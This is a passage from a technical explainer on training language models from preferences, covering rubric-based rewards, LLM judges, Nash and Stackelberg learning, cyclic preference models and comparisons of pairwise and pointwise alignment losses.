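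The relative step removes some of the arbitrariness of the scale. Each answer that avoids the error gains 4/14, but those points cancel out if every answer in the group avoids it. Anything else that raises every score for a prompt equally, such as an easy question or a generous rubric, also cancels out, as it does in a pairwise loss.

However, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences between scores. If all the scores in a group lie between 0.78 and 0.80, GRPO gives their differences as much weight as a spread from 0 to 1. The judge's random errors may then determine which answers training encourages. If all the scores are equal, the group provides no training signal.

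### The evidence from Rubrics as Rewards

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the final answer. This check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using longer rubrics to train models on tasks that have no checkable answer and to penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

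Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. They also trained the same model for comparison, using the judge's overall grade from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

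On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on the overall grade. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was 7%. HealthBench probably favours the method because it also grades answers with rubrics, which doctors wrote. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

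The rubric writer had also seen a reference answer, while the judge giving the overall grade had not. A second experiment separates the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Reference answer used? | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | No | 23.9% |
| Overall grade | Yes | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | No | 32.0% |
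| Rubric written by a model | Yes | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | – | 34.8% |

The rubric raised the overall grade by 8.1 percentage points without a reference answer and by 4.2 with one. The reference answer alone raised it by 7.8 points, so much of the difference between the first and fourth rows comes from the reference answer. Model-written rubrics did about as well as those written by people, which matters because few developers could afford to have doctors write thousands of them.

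The details of the rubric mattered less than one would expect from the formula. The best results came from implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the rubric but gives a single grade. Removing the labels showing how important each criterion was raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the negative criteria made no difference, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. But rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed checklist of whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful.

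Rubrics also seem to help weaker judges. A rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the judge's size in any simple way.

### Judges that reason before grading

A judge can also grade an answer without a rubric by writing a critique first. The critique shows what the judge considered, but developers can't correct the criteria in advance, and the judge may apply different ones to the next answer. A *pairwise judge* also reasons in writing, but it picks the better of two answers, so developers have to turn its verdicts into rewards, for example by counting how often each answer wins.

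*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses about 21,000 human comparisons to train a judge that can then grade a single answer without comparing it to another. For each comparison during training, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. Training rewards each score for the preferred answer that is above the rejected answer's average, and each score for the rejected answer that is below the preferred answer's average.

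In another version, the reward increased with the gap between the scores. Training collapsed because the judge kept making its scores more extreme even after their order was correct.

Song, Xie and colleagues also trained other kinds of reward model on the same data, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter language model. The figures are average accuracy on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

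| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score only, squared-error loss | 68.9% |
| Score only, Bradley-Terry loss | 71.6% |
| Critique and score for one answer | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 77.7% |

The judge that graded single answers beat the Bradley-Terry model by 5.5 points and came within 0.6 points of the pairwise judge. Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement over Bradley-Terry. Removing the critique from a smaller version of the judge lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points.

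Grading answers separately makes it harder to tell similar ones apart. The judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores for each answer cut this to about 0.5% and raised accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but required eight times as much grading. *J1* (2025) also found that a judge that sees one answer at a time separates good answers from bad ones less clearly than a pairwise judge.

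### The cost of judging a group

GRPO requires a reward for every answer in a group, so the number of judge runs a method needs can determine whether developers can use it. As with human annotators, comparing every pair takes many more judgements than grading each answer once, and checking each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

| Method | Judge calls for 8 answers |
|---|---|
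| All answers ranked together | 1 |
| One grade per answer | 8 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 |
| One call per criterion, six criteria | 48 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 |

Grading with a rubric therefore takes little compute only if the judge marks several criteria in one call. Judges can also write more when comparing two answers than when grading one. In *J1*, pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison, and the judge of single answers wrote 300 to 400 per answer. At those lengths, comparing every pair among eight answers takes about 14,000 tokens, while grading each answer once takes about 2,800.

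Developers can save calls by comparing every answer with one fixed opponent, but *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, warns that the rewards then depend on which opponent they choose. Song, Xie and colleagues built a judge that grades answers separately. It needed 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for a pairwise judge. Training their judge took 22 hours longer, but using it to train a policy saved 61 hours.

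Judging that uses less compute may give a worse reward. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, using the same rubrics in three ways. In the first, the judge scored each report separately. In the second, it compared every pair. The third was a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison earned a point and met another winner in the next round. The team repeated the tournament with new pairings and turned the total points into rewards. The table shows the results for eight reports per prompt, with training times for the first pass through the data.

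| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Quality after one pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |

After one pass, comparing reports worked clearly better than scoring them separately, but the average for separate scoring covers methods with very different results. One of them, which normalizes the scores for each criterion separately, reached 50.7 after two passes, level with comparing every pair. The tournament results were erratic. A tournament with three repeats worked best after one pass, while a different tournament with eight repeats was best after two, at 55.1. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same model judged the reports during training and graded the final results.

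The number of judge calls was a poor guide to training time. A single tournament needed seven calls per prompt, one fewer than separate scoring, but training took 59.7 hours. Each comparison requires the judge to read two long reports, and later rounds can't start until the earlier ones finish.

A judge may be more consistent when it sees competing answers together than when it scores each one separately. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this with eight answers to each of 500 prompts that combined text and images. The judge evaluated the same answers four times. Ranking them together instead of scoring them separately reduced the variance of the rewards between repeats by 37.6%. Some of this reduction may come from how the method converts ranks into rewards, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

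### Rubrics in Yuanbao Search

Tencent uses rubrics in Yuanbao Search, a search engine that finds web pages and has a language model write one answer from them. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *From Relevance to Utility*. They apply the rubric to the set of documents the language model will read. A set can be poor even if every document is relevant, for instance when they all cover a product's performance and none gives its price.

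To write a rubric, the system has ChatGPT, Claude and GLM each answer the user's query using live web searches. It extracts criteria from their answers and merges them into a general outline. A language model then uses the top 15 search results to make the criteria specific. For example, "performance" might become a requirement to report that a new chip is 3.5 times as fast at AI tasks as the previous one. The system checks numbers, names and recent facts against search results before accepting a criterion.

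The search engine's selector picks three to eight documents from a list of about 20. During training, it makes eight different selections for each query, and a judge scores each one against the rubric. GRPO reinforces the selections that score above the group's average. For the others, training moves the selector towards the group's best selection, more strongly the further a selection fell short.

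Lu and colleagues checked the rubrics against people's verdicts on 2,000 pairs of document sets. The judge agreed with people on 79.3% of pairs with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Giving every criterion equal weight lowered agreement only to 79.0%, which is similar to Gunjal and colleagues' finding that importance labels were unnecessary. But removing the negative criteria cut agreement to 72.8%, whereas it had made no difference in the medical experiment. The results probably differ because Tencent's rubrics draw on the search results themselves, so they can list faults that the documents actually have.

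Tencent tested the new system on 5% of Yuanbao's traffic for 14 days. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, people preferred the new system's answers more often than the old system's, by a margin of 8.52 percentage points. This is useful evidence from real users' queries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on rubric scores, because the old system had learned largely from clicks and other user behaviour and Tencent changed several parts of it at once. In offline tests of the selector, imitating a stronger model raised the usefulness score from 9.45 to 9.70, and adding reinforcement learning raised it only to 9.73.

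The ranker that orders documents before selection still learns from score differences. A small model grades each document from 0 to 3 using the rubric, which replaces clicks as the source of the labels. A pairwise margin loss then trains the ranker to keep the documents' scores at least as far apart as their grades.

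## Learning which answer wins without scoring each one

Rubrics, ratings and reward models all give each answer a number. Some researchers think that comparisons are good data but that one number per answer summarizes them badly. Zeng and colleagues explain that scores can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete, meaning the person can rank any two answers, and transitive, meaning that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

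In the earlier example of three people, each person's preferences were transitive, but the group's formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability 2/3. The Bradley-Terry model gave all three answers the same score. Training a policy on those scores does not push it away from the reference model, although the group has a clear preference on every pair.

### Treating preference as a game

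Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a game between two policies. Each policy gives an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that answer to the other one. A policy that always gives A wins only a third of the time against one that always gives C. But a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent. Against A, for example, its chance of winning is

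$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac12$$

where the three terms are for answering A, B and C. No other policy can guarantee as much. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*.

When the groups differ in size, the equilibrium is less even. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer under different objectives, assuming the reference model gives all three equally often.

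| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bradley-Terry score, penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better, and they point out that it changes smoothly with the population. When the groups are almost equal in size, a tiny shift can change which answer scores highest, and a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty then switches entirely to the new one. The penalty makes this switch much less abrupt, as the second row suggests.

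However, the equilibrium doesn't choose answers in proportion to how many people favour them. B is the favourite of 30% of people but appears only 20% of the time, while C appears 40% of the time because it beats A. A policy that no rival can beat may not be the one that satisfies people most on average.

Munos and colleagues also show that maximizing scores can select the less preferred policy even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose one policy's answers score 10 a tenth of the time and −0.5 otherwise, while another policy's answers always score 0. The first policy has the higher average, 0.55, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the second policy's answer 56% of the time.

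### How Nash learning works

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another. Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then train it on people's choices.

Munos and colleagues add that a preference model depends less on which pairs the developers collected than fitted scores do, because it predicts each pair separately. But if the data include no comparison of A with C, the model still has to predict that result from other examples.

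The full objective includes a penalty for both players:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The opponent $\pi'$ minimizes the total, so the plus sign before the last term means that it is also penalized for moving away from the reference model. With these penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

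In each training step, the policy and an opponent answer the same prompt. The preference model estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses this probability as the reward.

A policy that plays only against its latest version can cycle through the answers. If it mostly gives A, it learns to give C, then B, then A again. The average of all its past versions may still approach the equilibrium, but developers would have to store many copies of a large model. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues instead use an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference model. If the two count equally and give an answer with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the blend gives it a weight of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.2$ before rescaling. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium if it can adjust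 the probability of every answer separately. A neural network can't do this, so the proof doesn't cover language models.

Nash-MD was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred one version's summaries to those of an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. That result helped start this line of research, but the models are now several generations old.

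### How the score difference returns

Later methods train the policy directly, without a reinforcement learning algorithm. They start from a rule that makes an answer more likely if it often beats the current policy's answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of answer $y$ against that policy's answers, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. As in DPO, subtracting one answer's equation from another's removes the rescaling constant:

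$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)} = \eta\,\big[P(y\succ\pi_t) - P(y'\succ\pi_t)\big]$$

The left side is a difference between two implicit rewards, with the previous policy as the reference model. *Direct Nash Optimization*, or DNO, trains the policy with DPO's logistic function on this difference. *Iterative Nash policy optimization*, or INPO, uses a squared error. In Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, INPO's loss has essentially this form:

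$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - w\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - (1-w)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l\mid x)} - c\right)^2$$

The weight $w$ determines how strongly the loss pulls the policy towards the original reference model, and $c$ is a fixed target for the difference.

INPO never calculates a win rate. It uses a fixed target, which is enough if the current policy generates both answers. The loss pushes the difference towards $c$ when $y$ wins and towards $-c$ when $y'$ wins. Each answer is compared with many others from the current policy, so the best fit raises its log-probability in proportion to its average win rate. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello (2024) reports a similar equivalence for IPO, where minimizing the squared loss on answers that the policy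 generates during training amounts to finding the Nash equilibrium by self-play.

These methods therefore give each answer a number, its win rate against the current policy, but unlike a fixed score, it is updated as the policy changes. In the even cycle, C has the highest win rate while the policy mostly gives A, and B has the highest once the policy has moved to C. But the loss still depends only on a difference between the two answers, so both their probabilities can fall together, as in DPO.

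### What practical Direct Nash Optimization does

The practical version of DNO avoids calculating win rates, which takes many comparisons. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and tested it on two small models. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then graded all six from 0 to 6. The team paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower, allowing a slightly smaller gap when the model's own answer beat GPT-4o's. They then trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss. They did this three times, using new prompts each time and reusing some earlier pairs.

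This procedure gives each answer a single score and uses a loss that depends on a score difference, the two features that Nash learning was meant to remove. Because each answer has a single score, the training pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the procedure as an iterative form of DPO and say that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to it.

After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO on an existing dataset. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, although its average answer became more than five times as long. Replacing GPT-4o as the grader with Llama 3.1 70B preserved 62% of the 8B model's gain.

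GPT-4o probably explains part of the improvement. It wrote sample answers, graded the candidates, judged the final results and was also the opponent. In a separate set of runs, removing its sample answers lowered the result by at least 6 percentage points. The ordinary DPO model was trained on answers from older models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Nash theory contributed. The team also trained each version only once, in 2024, and published the study two years later.

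### Letting one policy answer the other

A Nash equilibrium may require a policy to answer at random, which is undesirable where users need consistency. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids this by making the players take turns. A *leader* answers first, then a *follower* sees that answer and tries to write one that people would prefer. One language model can play both roles, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the follower.

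With the 40–30–30 population above, the leader always gives A, because A's worst defeat is the narrowest. A loses to C 60% of the time, while B loses to A, and C to B, 70% of the time. The follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A.

The follower could help a user who rejects the first answer. In the even cycle, a user who wants A has a 70% chance of seeing it in three independent draws from the Nash policy. The follower goes round the cycle, so the user always sees A by the third try. But with only three possible answers, any method that never repeated itself would do equally well.

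Pásztor and colleagues compared their method with Nash-MD on three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. They used the same preference model to provide the training signal and to evaluate the results.

| Model size (parameters) | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

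The follower's advantage disappeared in the larger models, even though the follower, unlike Nash-MD, had a draft to improve. Pásztor and colleagues say that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have helped.

Both methods easily beat an RLHF baseline, but that baseline was weak. The smallest RLHF model had collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics. Its answers did well on brevity and simplicity, two of the five qualities in the preference model, and poorly on the other three.

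### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A preference model that reads two answers at once is slow, because it has to run once for every pair. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, process each answer only once, but produce both a score and a short list of numbers called a vector. The predicted probability that $y_i$ beats $y_j$ is $\sigma(s)$, where

$$s(y_i,y_j) = \underbrace{r(y_i)-r(y_j)}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top} W v_j}_{\text{cycles}}$$

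The matrix $W$ makes the second term change sign when the answers swap places. With two-dimensional vectors, we can treat the answers as points on a circle and the second term as a constant times the sine of the angle from $y_i$ to $y_j$. If A, B and C are 120° apart and the constant is 0.8, the term is 0.69 for A against B, B against C and C against A. Each answer then beats the next with probability 2/3, as in the cycle.

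The ranking term is also necessary. On the circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so no fourth point can beat A, B and C together. Adding a high enough score lets a fourth answer beat all three. More dimensions also help, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number of dimensions fails for some cycles.

The improvement was small on RewardBench 2, an ordinary test that mostly measures whether a model can pick the best of four answers. The figures are average accuracy.

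| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cyclic term only, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Ranking and cyclic terms, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Small design choices had effects of a similar size. In one version of the Llama model, removing a restriction on vector length raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

Huang and colleagues then used the Gemma-based preference models to train a policy over three rounds. Training with the new model gave a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. But they gave the cyclic term no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second and 42% in the third, and they gave the ranking term extra weight throughout. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that cycles matter.

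The two terms also don't separate cleanly in practice. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues infer that the cyclic term may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking. Its size therefore doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Finding answers the policy rarely writes

INPO learns only from answers that its own policies generate, so training may miss an answer that would beat the current policy if the reference model almost never produces it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the number of samples INPO needs grows at least in proportion to $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, which is about 12 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 72 billion when $\beta$ is 0.01. This is a worst case, and ordinary training may need far fewer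 samples.

Nan and colleagues add a second policy, the *explorer*, which looks for answers on which the current policy and some alternative would disagree most, given how little can be learned about that disagreement from the existing comparisons. Another term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last one. They prove that the full method avoids the exponential growth. For language models, they use an approximation called DENPO, which needs less computation but isn't covered by the proof.

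The table shows average win rates, adjusted for response length, on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training with INPO or DENPO. Each method was run three times at each of four step sizes. Before this training, the model scored 34.8%.

| Step size relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

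DENPO was no better than INPO at the default step size, but it kept improving at larger steps that ruined INPO. Its best result was 4.6 points higher than INPO's best, a clear difference given the small variation between runs. The penalty was also weaker at the two largest steps, so step size was not the only change. Exploration may not be the main cause of the gain, because the term that keeps successive policies close could also have stabilized training.

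### How much cycling researchers have found

Pásztor and colleagues measured cycles directly, but in preferences they constructed. They trained five reward models on HelpSteer2, one for each quality that people had rated in its answers: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated the models as voters, with simpler and shorter answers counting as better. For each prompt, they collected 20 answers and recorded which answer in each pair won the vote. The results contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

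A prompt counts toward this figure if it has even one cycle, and its 20 answers contain 1,140 possible groups of three. If the five voters ranked the answers independently and at random, about 79 of those groups would form cycles on average. In the results, 43% of prompts had no cycles and another 33% had between one and nine, counting cycles of every length. Some cycles may be errors, because the reward models for four of the five qualities matched the human ratings on only 59% to 65% of held-out pairs.

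Huang and colleagues also constructed the cycles in their test. They used the different quality ratings in UltraFeedback to arrange three answers to each prompt in a loop, then added a fourth that beat all three. Their model learned these preferences almost perfectly, which confirms that it can represent a cycle, but the researchers chose the share of cycles in the test.

Other experiments trained on preferences that contained no cycles. Nan and colleagues took preferences from a reward model that gives each answer one score, which always produces a consistent ranking. Wu and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, where INPO reached 56.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO reached 54.4%. An ability to handle cycles therefore can't explain INPO's advantage there.

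Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier reports of cycles in the choices of both humans and AI judges. But none of these experiments measured how often people's choices between chatbot answers form cycles. Researchers can't measure this from ordinary preference datasets, because most answers appear in only one comparison. They would need many people to judge all three pairs among the same three answers.

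## Whether dropping the score difference improves training

Likelihood displacement can happen whenever a developer runs DPO on ordinary data, even if nobody has cyclic preferences. A pointwise loss makes it less likely, but in the most careful comparison so far, pointwise losses produced worse models than pairwise ones. Developers can also add a term to a pairwise loss to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling.

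### Why both answers can fall together

The same parameters produce every answer a model gives, so a training step aimed at one answer also changes the probability of others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what this means for a pair. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. A preference loss moves the parameters in the direction $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, where $d_w$ is how hard it pushes the preferred answer up and $d_l$ is how hard it pushes the rejected answer down. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by

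$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \|g_w\|^2 - d_l\, g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\, g_w\!\cdot g_l - d_l \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The squared lengths $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$ push each answer's probability in the intended direction. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large and counteracts both changes. Yuan and colleagues call this effect *gradient entanglement*.

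DPO always gives the two answers equal weights. Suppose the squared lengths are 1 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one, the inner product is 1.5, and $\eta$ is 1.

| Weights (preferred, rejected) | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| 1 and 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 1 and 0.3 | +0.55 | +0.3 | +0.25 |

With equal weights, both answers become less likely while the margin grows. A pointwise loss allows unequal weights, and with 1 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. But if the rejected answer gets too little weight, both become more likely, which is dangerous if the rejected answer is harmful. In this example, the preferred answer's weight has to be between 1.5 and 2.67 times the rejected answer's. The right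 range differs from pair to pair, so no fixed ratio suits a whole dataset. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which explains why DPO tends to make both answers less likely rather than more likely.

Good and bad answers can have similar gradients because they share many words. Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both also contained the word "sentiment". A longer shared ending reduced its probability further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were often nearly the same. Training on a correct proof paired with a copy containing one mistake should therefore risk making the correct proof less likely.

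The formulas didn't fully predict this result. For the answers with shared endings, the measured inner products were small enough that the preferred answer should have become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation, which assumes very small steps, wasn't accurate enough.

### How a pointwise loss changes the weights

At the start of training, a pointwise loss doesn't necessarily weight answers better than DPO does. The implicit rewards of both answers in a pair are zero, so cross-entropy and KTO with its default settings give them equal weight. If a batch contains both answers, the first step under either loss goes in the same direction as DPO's.

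The weights on the two answers diverge as their implicit rewards change. In the same example, with $\beta = 1$, suppose the implicit rewards have fallen to −0.2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one.

| Loss | Push on preferred | Push on rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| KTO, reference point at zero | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.27 | 2.0 |

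If the gradients haven't changed, cross-entropy's next step will make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, because its ratio is now between 1.5 and 2.67. KTO's ratio is still too low, so both answers will keep getting less likely for a while. KTO responds more slowly because it adjusts an answer less the further that answer is from the reference point. Yuan and colleagues make no general prediction for KTO because developers can change its ratio by weighting good and bad answers differently.

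They did test a related method, SPPO (self-play preference optimization), whose loss pulls each answer towards its own fixed target. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries. DPO tended to make both summaries less likely, while SPPO made the preferred ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. NCA had a similar effect on preferred answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But even under SPPO, the log-probabilities of the two summaries still tended to rise and fall together from step to step. A pointwise loss changes the weights on the two gradients but doesn't remove the inner product between them.

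### Eight losses under the same conditions

Keeping the preferred answer's probability high doesn't guarantee a better model. The best evidence on quality comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026), which compares four pairwise losses with four it classes as pointwise. All eight train the policy directly on preference pairs.

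The pairwise losses were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). ORPO scores an answer by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability adjusted for length, so it needs no reference model. The pointwise losses were APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO). ASFT uses the same log-odds as ORPO but applies cross-entropy to each answer separately. Cal-DPO is partly pairwise, because it adds a separate target for each answer to a loss on the difference between their scores.

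ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine preference training with imitation of the preferred answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages so that every loss started from the same imitation-trained model. They also added an adjustable $\beta$ to ORPO and ASFT. For each method they tried at least six values of $\beta$, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

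Tuning sometimes mattered far more than the choice of loss. On Reddit summaries, adjusting $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 percentage points and ORPO's by 7.0. A comparison that leaves one method poorly tuned can therefore produce a misleading ranking.

The table shows the tuned results. The summarization scores are win rates against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard also use AI judges, and the mathematics score is the average percentage of correct answers across six tests.

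| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
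| Cal-DPO | mixed | 91.4 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On the easy summarization task, pairwise and pointwise losses performed about equally well, apart from ASFT. With both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks. The same was true in mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and those results are especially useful because they don't depend on an AI judge.

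The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained for chat, the pairwise losses led by an average of only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the groups' scores overlapped, and Cal-DPO and ASFT scored slightly higher than SimPO.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on the larger Llama probably isn't due to luck in choosing settings. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, the worst pairwise loss scored 25.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and the best pointwise one scored 22.8. They also checked all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four, and none produced a larger gap between group averages than the split into pairwise and pointwise. That split is therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but the check doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the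 team repeated the training.

The eight losses differ in several ways, so comparisons that keep the scoring formula and change only the loss are more informative. In one such comparison, ORPO, which is pairwise, beat the pointwise ASFT by 7.4 points on ArenaHard. Two more comparisons use the scoring formulas from AlphaPO and f-DPO, each with a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise versions scored 31.6 and 28.4, against 29.2 and 27.5 for the pointwise versions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the pairwise versions led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

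### A possible reason for the pairwise advantage

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between prompts. A pairwise loss ignores these differences, so a pair scored 3 and 1 has the same DPO loss as a pair scored 1 and −1.

Cross-entropy distinguishes the two pairs. Adding up its gradients for the preferred score $r_w$ and the rejected score $r_l$ gives

$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

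For scores of 1 and −1, the total is zero. For 3 and 1, it is 0.68, so training lowers the two scores on balance, even though they are already in the right order. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this adjustment uses some of the model's limited capacity, leaving less for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

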